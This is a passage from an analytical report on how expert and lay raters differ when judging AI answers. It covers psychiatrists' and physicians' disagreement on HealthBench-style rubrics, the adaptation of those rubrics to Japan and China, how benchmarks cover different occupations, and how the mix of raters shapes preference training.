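Even in the studies that gave both groups the same answers, the experts and lay raters worked under different conditions.

| Study | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | $75 for ten judgments of quality | about $15 an hour |
| Wang and colleagues | a draw for one $100 gift card | $10 for about 15 minutes |
| Chi and colleagues | 60 answers each, with the original rubric | three answers each, with a rubric adapted for lay people |

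If a comparison took six minutes, the MFA writers earned $75 an hour, five times as much as the other graduates. In the counseling study, lay participants earned the equivalent of $40 an hour, while a therapist's chance of winning the gift card was worth $4.35. The experts disagreed with lay people in the study that paid experts much more than lay people, but agreed with them in the one that paid experts less. People who earn more may read more carefully, but two studies on different subjects can't show that pay caused the difference.

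Recruitment also differed. Wang and colleagues found therapists through professional mailing lists and personal contacts, and the MFA writers came from a few well-known programs. Therapists who answer an unpaid survey may be unusually curious about new technology, which could make their ratings differ from those of other therapists.

Researchers could better distinguish between the explanations by giving both groups the same pay, time and practice, and by including answers with known mistakes. Both groups would rate the answers, learn what the mistakes were, and rate the answers again. If the lay raters then came to agree with the experts, the original gap came mainly from the experts knowing more facts. If a gap remained, it would more likely come from taste, caution or a different idea of what is useful.

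That experiment still would not show whether an answer helped anyone. Chi's lay raters read about strangers' problems, and Wang and colleagues warn that a poorly rated answer may have greater therapeutic value. The person whose friend canceled dinner may be glad to hear that she is right but lose the friendship because of it. Researchers would have to follow the people who received the answers to learn whether experts or lay people are better at predicting such results.

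## How far experts agree with one another

Comparing experts with lay people assumes that the experts share a view. Chi and colleagues could make that assumption only by leaving out the answers on which their two counseling experts disagreed. If equally qualified experts often disagree about the same answer, what a model learns depends partly on which of them the developer hires.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

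Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far experts agree in mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying the severity of the problem and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, rated the 360 answers for eight qualities without knowing which model had written each one. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales together and discussing practice ratings.

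Their agreement was still poor. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline. The last three columns show each psychiatrist's average rating. On every scale, 5 is the best score, so a 5 for harm means the answer was safe.

| Quality | Single-rater ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
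| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) for all eight qualities together was 0.269, so only about 27 percent of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that in field trials of the DSM-5, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, chance-corrected agreement on major depression was 0.28.

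The largest gap, 1.69 points, was on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and points to professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. C said in an interview that an answer earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

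Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that more discussion could not resolve. The wording of the scale may also have contributed. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", which supports C's strict reading. A score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but stays within its limits fits neither description, so A and C had to decide for themselves how to score it. A clearer scale might have closed much of the gap, but its author, rather than the raters, would then have had to decide whether chatbots should give the disclaimer.

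The psychiatrists disagreed more about dangerous situations. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean, which was 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They call suicide and self-harm the most disputed subjects, although hallucinations scored slightly higher in their data, at 0.602. Still, seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

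The difference in these averages is modest. For comparison, the average distance from the mean is 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and 0.44 for ratings of 3, 4 and 4. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so it could be very small. Still, it is worrying that agreement was no better on suicide, where a bad answer can lead to a death.

### What the interviews explain

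After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three approaches, which they call safety-first, engagement-centered and culturally informed. Psychiatrist A always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat and not try again. C stressed that an answer suited to one community might be completely wrong for another.

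Good doctors could plausibly differ in these ways. A and B could both be trying to prevent a suicide and still rank two answers in opposite orders, because one fears bad advice and the other fears losing the person. But with only one psychiatrist for each approach, the study can't separate the effects of a school of thought from those of one person's habits. The researchers also searched the interviews for explanations of patterns they had already found in the ratings, which makes a neat explanation easier to find.

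The harm ratings fit this explanation badly. A 5 on the harm scale means no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most danger, which would match C's strictness about empathy and boundaries. If C followed the scale, C considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did, including the one whose approach was "safety-first". If C read the scale in reverse, some of the disagreement is a mistake. Neither possibility supports the claim that all the disagreement was principled.

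### HealthBench's physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* covers a much larger dataset, with 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Yet the physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments.

Both figures can be true because the 2.4 percent measures only whether some physicians say "met" more often than others. Suppose two doctors each approve 77 answers out of 100. They are equally lenient, so the doctor's identity explains none of the variation in ratings, but if each rejects a different 23, they disagree on 46 of the 100. The psychiatrists did differ in leniency, perhaps because a five-point scale for empathy leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no question about one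 criterion.

Disagreement between physicians accounts for only part of the 81.8 percent of variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. The statistical model included only the physician and the criterion, so the unexplained variation also includes ordinary differences between answers. For example, two physicians may agree that one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't.

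Disagreement between physicians grading the same case accounts for roughly 62 percent of the total variance in their yes-or-no judgments. When two physicians give opposite judgments, the variance within the pair is 0.5. Pairs disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, so the average within-pair variance is 0.5 × 0.225, or about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. The calculation treats every case as having two graders, as 94.1 percent did.

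| Source of variation | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 15.8% | published |
| Some answers are better, and the physicians agree | about 22% | rough calculation |
| Some physicians are generally more lenient | 2.4% | published |
| Physicians judge the same answer differently, case by case | about 60% | rough calculation |

The first two rows, about 38 percent, reflect what the physicians were judging. The comparable figure for the psychiatrists was 27 percent, so HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another somewhat more. But the gap between the two studies is much smaller than it appears from the 2.4 percent figure.

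The 60 percent could include both firm clinical opinions and careless clicks, and the data can't separate them because no physician graded the same case twice. The analysis cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If grading chatbot answers is similar, a good part of the disagreement between experts comes from individual experts being inconsistent.

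Differences in values might explain some of the remaining disagreement. The analysis classed about 70 percent of HealthBench's criteria as value judgments rather than facts or procedures. That figure is weak because three language models did the sorting, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.43. Their individual estimates ranged from 71 to 91 percent. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more value-laden wording, but the wording and length of the criteria and answers together explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement.

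Missing information was a better indicator of how far physicians agreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which messages left out something important and which raised questions that medicine can't settle.

| Type of message | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Important information missing or unclear | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Neither | 13.2% |

Psychiatrist B said psychiatrists can disagree because rating an answer means imagining who will receive it: "I might imagine a different person than you do." A note that the user lives alone or already has a therapist might bring two psychiatrists' ratings closer together without changing either one's principles. Developers could easily add such details to their prompts. But these categories explained only about 3 percent of the disagreement, and real users often leave such details out.

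### How a panel comes to look reliable

Some studies report much higher agreement, partly because they measure it differently. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counseling experts rate 18 Japanese sessions in which one AI model played the counselor and another the client. On four of the five scales, the single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26, about the same as for the psychiatrists. On those same scales, the ICC for the experts' averaged ratings was between 0.79 and 0.84, which is considered excellent under the usual guideline.

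Both figures describe the same ratings. A developer that buys one expert's opinion on each answer should look at the lower figure.

Even the higher figure overstates the reliability here. It matches the formula's result for 15 raters, but each session had only eight to ten. For nine raters, the formula gives between 0.69 and 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues caution that the averaged figures do not directly measure the reliability of each session's mean score.

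The fifth scale, which rated how well the counselor handled a client's reasons for not changing, had a single-rater ICC of only 0.03. The simulated clients were so compliant that they rarely gave such reasons. The ICC compares differences between items with differences between raters, so it falls when the items are very similar, even if the raters nearly agree. This may also have lowered the psychiatrists' figures for harm, since their average ratings were all close to 4 or above.

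Very bad answers, by contrast, make it easier for experts to agree. In Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, five senior specialists scored diagnoses and prescriptions by 16 AI models and 60 physicians. The ICC for their averaged scores ranged from 0.748 to 0.940, or about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single rater. Some of the models' answers were easy to score. One model gave 42 of 60 patients the same diagnosis, including a woman with metastatic breast cancer and a patient with kidney disease.

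The five specialists agreed much less when they scored only the physicians' reports. For the choice of herbs, the single-rater figure was about 0.29, compared with 0.66 for the models' reports, even though they used the same scale for both. The lower figure is close to the psychiatrists'.

| Panel | Single-rater ICC | Averaged ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.09–0.30 | 0.22–0.56 |
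| 15 counseling experts, four of five scales (Kiuchi and colleagues) | 0.20–0.26 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Five specialists, all reports (Xie and colleagues) | about 0.37–0.76 | 0.75–0.94 |
| Five specialists, physicians' reports only (Xie and colleagues) | about 0.26–0.64 | 0.64–0.90 |

A developer that tests its experts on a mix of good and terrible answers will overestimate how well they agree on good ones. This matters more as models improve, because most comparisons will be between two reasonable answers. HealthBench's physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, although this is partly a result of how the analysis measured quality.

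A panel can agree closely and still be wrong. The five specialists agreed well on patients' "syndromes," which are diagnostic categories in traditional Chinese medicine. They had learned the same system, so their agreement isn't evidence that treatment based on it works.

### Questions with a right answer

Experts should agree most when an answer is either right or wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten German physicians marked AI answers to 200 questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question had five AI answers. The physicians saw a reference answer but did not discuss their marks or practice together.

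Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1 percent of the answers, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61. Even without a training session, they agreed far more than the psychiatrists did. But when the same physicians rated how difficult each question was, their agreement fell to 0.21. Difficulty is a matter of impression, and the flashcards gave no reference for it.

Two physicians who give opposite verdicts on a factual answer can't both be right, so the remaining disagreement about correctness sets a minimum for expert error. If pairs split on about 16 percent of answers, the average physician must have been wrong on at least 8 percent. Some of this is strictness rather than error, because the rules also told physicians to mark vague or incomplete answers as incorrect. But the reference answers probably raised agreement. A wrong reference answer could have misled all ten physicians in the same direction,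 and their agreement would have hidden the mistake.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed about 75 percent of the time, and only 48 percent of the time on atypia. The pathologists were only naming what they saw on a slide, so different views about how to treat patients can hardly explain the disagreement. Experts can mislabel a case even when values aren't involved, and these results suggest they do so most often in borderline cases such as atypia.

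One safeguard is to let experts abstain when they lack the expertise to judge an answer, as Philipp and colleagues told physicians to do. The typical physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Even specialists need this option, since a neurologist may know little about skin diseases.

Another safeguard is a deciding vote. Outside the 200 shared questions, two physicians rated each of 18,000 answers, and 2,770 answers still had no majority. A tenth physician then rated these and settled 2,537 of them. This costs less than having three physicians rate every answer, but one person decided about 14 percent of the labels. If that physician was unusually strict about incomplete answers, the final labels reflect that strictness.

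### What averaging does to disagreement

Averaging ratings makes the result more accurate when people differ because they were tired or misread something. When experts differ because they apply different rules, the average can describe a judgment that none of them made. Suppose psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2. The average is 3, which neither psychiatrist chose and which the written scale defines as an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive.

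The average also doesn't give each expert equal influence. C gave 332 answers the same score, which lowers all their averages equally, so only A and B affect how those answers rank. But if a developer blocks every answer below a certain average, C's strictness can determine whether an answer passes. Ratings of 4, 4 and 2 average 3.33, which passes a threshold of 3 but fails one of 3.5. An engineer who sets that threshold may not realize that it determines how much C's opinion matters. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice, which it clearly is in this example.

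Psychiatrists who scored answers on rating scales had an ICC of 0.27, but they might not disagree as badly when choosing between two answers, as raters do for preference data. A strict psychiatrist and a lenient one may give very different scores and still choose the same answer, because a rater who is equally strict with both answers lowers both scores by the same amount. The psychiatrists would probably still disagree when one answer was warmer and the other more cautious.

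More discussion before the ratings might reduce the disagreement, but Jafari and colleagues are skeptical because experts might conform to the group without changing their minds. Discussion seems to have been more useful in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which describes a service for pregnant women in India. At first, neither the medical nor the technical experts knew the right criteria. They developed them by discussing early versions of the chatbot, and came up with rules such as never speculating about the sex of a fetus. They also drew up a policy that treats a severe headache with vision changes as a crisis during pregnancy, but as a reason for same-day care after the birth.

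That team was building one service for a known group of users, so it could reasonably settle on a single policy. A general chatbot serves both people in crisis and people who are only curious, and often can't tell them apart. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that developers store that approach with each rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers.

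They also suggest that strong disagreement should make a system more conservative or bring in a human reviewer. Bringing in a reviewer is sound, but making the system more conservative requires agreement on what "conservative" means, and that is part of what the psychiatrists disagree about. One might want the chatbot to say less and refer the user to a professional, while another might think that response is cold and would make the person close the chat.

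Keeping the ratings separate costs very little once a developer has paid for them, and a developer who keeps only the average can't recover the individual ratings. Xu, Santosh and Plank want to preserve disagreement as a record of human values, but it also has a more practical use. With only three psychiatrists, nobody can tell whether C's standard is rare or whether half the profession shares it. If the developer later hires thirty more, C's original ratings will help to answer that.

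A drawback of keeping each expert's scores separate is that a model trained to imitate each expert would learn their mistakes as well as their considered judgments. To tell the two apart, a developer could have experts score some of the same answers again a few weeks later and give a short reason each time. If Expert C gives a 2 again and still mentions the missing reminder, C is applying a rule, and the developer has to decide whether to follow it. If the score changes and C can't explain why, averaging is the right treatment.

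## Which countries and occupations expert-made tests cover

Experts can also disagree because they work in different countries, even when each is right about their own country. A doctor in Chicago tells someone with chest pain to call 911, while a doctor in Osaka tells them to call 119. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries all trained in the United States, so their ratings can't show how much differences between countries matter. HealthBench offers better evidence because researchers have tried to reuse its criteria in Japan. HealthBench's physicians cover 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and have practiced in 60 countries.

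### HealthBench in Japan

For *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the conversations and criteria by how well they suit Japanese medicine.

| Fit with Japanese medicine | Conversations | Criteria, as labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as they are | 4,106 | 1,956 |
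| Usable after changes | 716 | 2,855 |
| Unusable | 133 | 189 |

About 17 percent of the conversations didn't fit. People in most countries ask similar health questions, but what counts as a good answer depends more on the local health system.

Hisada and colleagues probably overestimate the share of criteria that need work, which they put at more than 60 percent. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, but the last column adds up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so Gemini seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole rubric. A single unsuitable criterion may have been enough to fail a rubric. If each of the 3,044 failed rubrics has only one unsuitable criterion, about 6 percent of all criteria are unsuitable.

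No Japanese doctor checked the labels. Some mismatches are obvious, such as questions about billing Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, or criteria that require an American or Russian suicide hotline. Others are doubtful. One rubric covers how long a person with psoriasis can use clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision. Gemini labeled the rubric unusable because clobetasol requires a prescription in Japan, but it also requires one in the United States.

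In another case, GPT-4.1 advised a person with diabetes to eat tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) for protein. The grading model marked a criterion as unmet, partly because the answer didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The answer also didn't recommend more protein to help the person feel full, which the criterion required, so the apparent preference for Western foods doesn't fully explain the mark.

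### What Japanese doctors changed

For *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 drafted Japanese versions of HealthBench conversations and criteria. A specialist physician accepted, rewrote or deleted each item, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The finished test has 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria.

The team changed 35 of the 79 conversations and about a third of the criteria (335) to fit Japanese medicine. Guidelines were the most common reason for a change, in 19 cases, followed by drugs and devices (15), care pathways (14), language (11) and emergency contacts (10). For example, the Japanese version uses Japan's blood-pressure categories and replaces an American insurer's list of approved providers with screening offered by cities and employers.

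The team picked many of the conversations because they seemed to need changes, and left out those meant for health workers, so the one-third figure is not an estimate for HealthBench as a whole.

The clearest example is a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers. Eighteen models each answered three times, and none of the 54 answers earned those points. After the physicians replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's, 119, 48 of the answers earned them. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the Japanese one.

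The foreign rule here came from Brazil, where it was sensible. It became wrong only when translation changed the patient's location to Japan. Hiring physicians from many countries therefore produces a collection of local criteria rather than criteria that work everywhere, and a developer needs to record which country each one is for.

These errors hardly affected the ranking of models. Roughly nine in ten pairs of models kept the same order, and the average score rose by only 0.027. But the verdict flipped on 17.7 percent of the reworded criteria when the team graded the same answers with both rubrics. Some of this is noise, since regrading unchanged criteria flipped 7.3 percent of verdicts. The average changed little because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out.

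Developers could probably use the translated test to find out which model is best. But if they trained a chatbot on the translated rubric, the chatbot would earn 9 points for giving someone in Osaka the number of a Brazilian ambulance service.

Some of the faults had nothing to do with Japan. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. In a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip a dose of an antidepressant, while another deducted 10 for recommending such a change without first consulting a psychiatrist. They attribute the contradiction to unreconciled criteria from several physicians.

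### A test written in China

Adapting a test takes fairly little time. The Japanese team budgeted about an hour of physicians' time per conversation. Zheng and colleagues instead had 141 physicians build their Chinese test, ClinConsensus, from scratch. The physicians drew its 2,500 cases, in 36 specialties, from their own experience in China or from anonymized patient records. The test's experts, patients and top-ranked guidelines all come from one health system, and some criteria also cover compliance with local regulations.

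ClinConsensus suits China much better than a translated test would, but it reflects a national outlook just as much as a test written by an American panel. It may also favor well-equipped hospitals, since Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for a good answer using replies from physicians at Class A tertiary hospitals, the top grade in China. A doctor in a village clinic might give different advice because the nearest scanner is hours away.

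Models met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent of the criteria. The team had removed cases on which earlier models scored above 50 percent, so these scores don't show that the models know little about Chinese medicine.

### Guidelines instead of doctors' opinions

Some researchers want tests to rely less on individual doctors, whatever their country. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench's dependence on expert opinion could turn doctors' regional biases and personal habits into a standard. They propose tying criteria to specific versions of clinical guidelines, the official recommendations for treating a condition. Chen and colleagues similarly object that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the medical evidence.

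Some criteria in the Japanese test depend on hypertension guidelines from 2025 and a vaccination policy for the 2026 fiscal year. Recording the version lets a developer find and update the affected criteria when either changes.

The proposal might not change many medical facts. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' real chats, with medical guidelines. An AI system matched the criteria to the guidelines, and the researchers checked the matches.

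| Relation to the guideline | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline acknowledges a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical (formatting, for example) | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89 percent of the clinical criteria, or 86 percent after allowing for errors, so the physicians' opinions mostly matched official medical opinion. But a criterion can be supported by a guideline and still be wrong for the user's country, for example if it requires the blood-pressure categories from an American guideline when the user lives elsewhere.

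The main objection is that guidelines are national too, and experts write them. Six specialists wrote the Dutch guideline described in *A multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline for minimally invasive surgery. Part 1*. They searched only for studies in English and Dutch, and involved no patients because the subject was so technical. A French guideline on back pain among workers who lift heavy loads had 24 authors and 50 reviewers, and relied on professional opinion as well as published research, according to *French good practice guidelines for medical and occupational surveillance*.

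Someone also has to choose between guidelines. In *The attitudes and beliefs of general practitioners towards clinical practice guidelines*, a study in the United Arab Emirates, a doctor complained that American and other associations disagreed about whether a common blood-sugar test can diagnose diabetes or only monitor it. The Living Library's *Beyond the Benchmark* quotes a blog post about a study in Kenya that found frontline health workers using more than 90 different guidelines. A developer that told its raters only to follow "the guideline" would still leave much of the choice to them.

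Guidelines can still be useful, even though the objection is correct. The French authors met ten times, and a national body checked them for conflicts of interest, which is far more scrutiny than most rubrics get. A guideline also has a known country and date, so a developer can replace an American one with a Japanese one, which isn't possible with a physician's unexplained preference. Local doctors would still have to choose the guideline and decide how many points each criterion deserves.

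### Wrong experts or too few cases

Even a test written by the right experts can serve a country poorly. If nobody asks a Nigerian doctor to write criteria about malaria, the test won't include what she knows about it. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 consumer health questions from six sets, including HealthBench.

| Condition | Questions | Share |
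|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 365 | 2.0% |
| Malaria | 39 | 0.21% |
| Tuberculosis | 25 | 0.13% |

Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Deaths are only a rough guide to how many questions a test should contain about each disease, since people may search far more often about a common but harmless rash. But 39 questions are too few to measure a model's performance on malaria precisely. If it got 10 percent of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

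These figures are mainly about which cases were chosen. Most of the questions came from web searches, a medical forum, or people's sleep and fitness data, with no panel of doctors deciding what to ask. Even if all 39 malaria questions came from HealthBench, they would be only about 1 percent of its questions from the public.

Developers need doctors who know Japan's emergency services to fix the chest-pain rubric, but the shortage of malaria questions requires collecting more questions. Some of HealthBench's existing physicians could probably write the criteria for those. Adding doctors from more countries to the panel won't help much if they keep getting the same cases.

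Other medical tests have gaps too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) examined 56 of them and found 16 that covered disorders of the muscles, bones and joints, but none that covered conditions that begin around birth. Translating a test doesn't fill such gaps, because a question about American practice is still about American practice in another language. Translation can reveal serious language problems, however. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated existing medical questions into 20 languages and found that models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

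*AfriMed-QA* (2024) has 15,275 questions, including contributions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Models scored lower on them than on US exam questions, but both the experts and the cases were different, so the result can't show which difference mattered more. Researchers could find out by giving African and American doctors the same malaria cases and comparing the criteria they write.

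### Whose jobs the tests cover

Tests of office work also leave out most occupations, even within one country. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their weight in the US economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how well 29 tests together cover American jobs, using a US government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. An AI judge matched test questions to these tasks, and a task counts as covered if it has at least five matching questions. Of the 923 occupations, 208 have at least one covered task.

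| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Even in the 208 occupations that the tests cover, most tasks are untested. The tests cover 924 tasks, an average of between four and five per occupation, while a typical occupation has about 20.

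Developers do test models on medicine, but the figure for healthcare is low partly because Mercor counted only tests in which a model carries out a task. That excludes tests in which a model gives advice, such as HealthBench. Many healthcare jobs also involve physical work that a chatbot can't do.

Law shows the differences within a profession more clearly. The tests cover many of the tasks lawyers do but barely any done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree. Mercor's APEX-1 test is narrower still. The company's *Benchmarking methodology* lists four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, primary care physician and "big law" associate (a junior lawyer at a large commercial firm). Such a lawyer may write excellent criteria for a merger agreement but have little experience of helping a tenant fight an eviction. The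 map also doesn't show which country's law the tests use, and that matters at least as much as the choice of guideline does in medicine.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks that tests cover barely or not at all. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells access to experts and measures AI systems with its own tests, so any gap in coverage is a possible product. Mercor acknowledges that its list of tests is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It also limited the number of tests per job family, so computing's lead may be even larger than the table suggests.

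An academic study summarized in *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* found much broader coverage than Mercor did. The tests it examined covered 56.5 percent of work activities, and GDPval alone covered 47.8 percent. The study's result may differ from Mercor's largely because it counts broad activities, while Mercor counts much more specific tasks. An activity such as analyzing information can occur in hundreds of jobs, so one test can cover it for all of them.

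These tests are only indirect evidence about training. AI companies rarely disclose which experts wrote their training data, and they may buy data for occupations that no public test covers. Mercor, for example, has recruited poets and comedians, whose work hardly resembles that of a banker or a consultant. Or companies may train most heavily on the jobs in well-known tests, because customers compare those scores. Suppliers could help settle the question by publishing how many experts they pay in each occupation and country, without naming their customers.

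## Whether changing the raters changes the model

Expert raters change a chatbot only if they prefer different answers from the people they replaced and that difference survives the filtering, merging and training that follow. A complete list of the experts who rated a dataset therefore wouldn't show what difference they made.

### From the pool to the chatbot

Suppose graduates prefer answer A to answer B 70 percent of the time, and everyone else prefers it 40 percent of the time. In a pool with 42 percent graduates, like the US workforce, A wins 0.42 × 70 + 0.58 × 40 = 52.6 percent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap between the two answers of ln(0.526/0.474), or 0.10. In a pool with 84 percent graduates, like Outlier's, A wins 65.2 percent of the time and the gap is 0.63.

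Training can exaggerate this difference, by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point (usually written β). If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/β). The last column below assumes a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and a chatbot that started out giving A and B equally often.

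| Graduates in the pool | Raters who choose A | Score gap | Chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 42% | 52.6% | 0.10 | 74% |
| 84% | 65.2% | 0.63 | 99.8% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the chatbot would copy the split among the raters. The last column is only a rough guide, because real training usually stops before it reaches this balance and a chatbot has far more than two possible answers. But it shows how a developer could hire a nearly evenly divided pool of raters and end up with a chatbot that mostly takes one side.

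The mix of raters matters only where the groups disagree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tested this with sequences of actions rather than chatbot answers. Most users favored one target, and this majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model learned to reward safe sequences, which all users wanted, but it also gave too much reward to the majority's target. In the same way, if doctors and crowdworkers all reject a poisonous dose, their ratings will train a chatbot to reject it too, whatever the mix of raters.

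### How far real groups differ

The 30-point gap between graduates and others is hypothetical. POPQUORN, a dataset presented in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), is a good place to start looking for real differences. It contains 45,000 responses from 1,484 Americans on Prolific. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race, but not by education. Some participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were and others how polite work emails were, both on five-point scales.

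| Raters compared | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |

More educated raters found the same emails slightly less polite than less educated raters did, but the two groups did not differ reliably on offensiveness. If a developer raised the share of graduates among its raters from 42 to 84 percent, the average politeness rating would fall by only about 0.06 points. For comparison, when other participants rewrote emails to make them more polite, the average rose from 2.8 to 3.6.

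Even the 0.06-point difference might not affect preference data. The analysis estimates one shift for each group across all emails, and a person who is equally strict with every email still makes the same choice between two of them. A reward model would learn which emails people prefer, and POPQUORN's published results don't show whether graduates' preferences differ from other raters'.

The results are also less certain than they look, because the statistical model accounts for differences between emails but apparently not between raters, who each judged 50. It therefore treats 50 ratings from one strict person much like single ratings from 50 people.

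A similar problem affects one of POPQUORN's more striking findings. The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project, which correlated with White participants' averages at 0.66 but with Black and Asian participants' at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suspect that most of the earlier raters were White. They may be right, but a sample that matches the US population has far more White raters than Black or Asian raters. Averaging over more people reduces random error, so White participants' averages would correlate better with almost any sensible score.

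Education had a clearer effect on accuracy. When participants highlighted the answer to a question in a short passage, those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those who had finished only high school. This was a modest advantage in ordinary reading, not in specialist knowledge. However, the official answers were sometimes wrong. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 cases where the participants' combined answer didn't fully match the official one, and found that the participants were right instead in eight of them.

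### Who gets to choose the model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains judgments closer to the ones that train a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked to AI models about subjects they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

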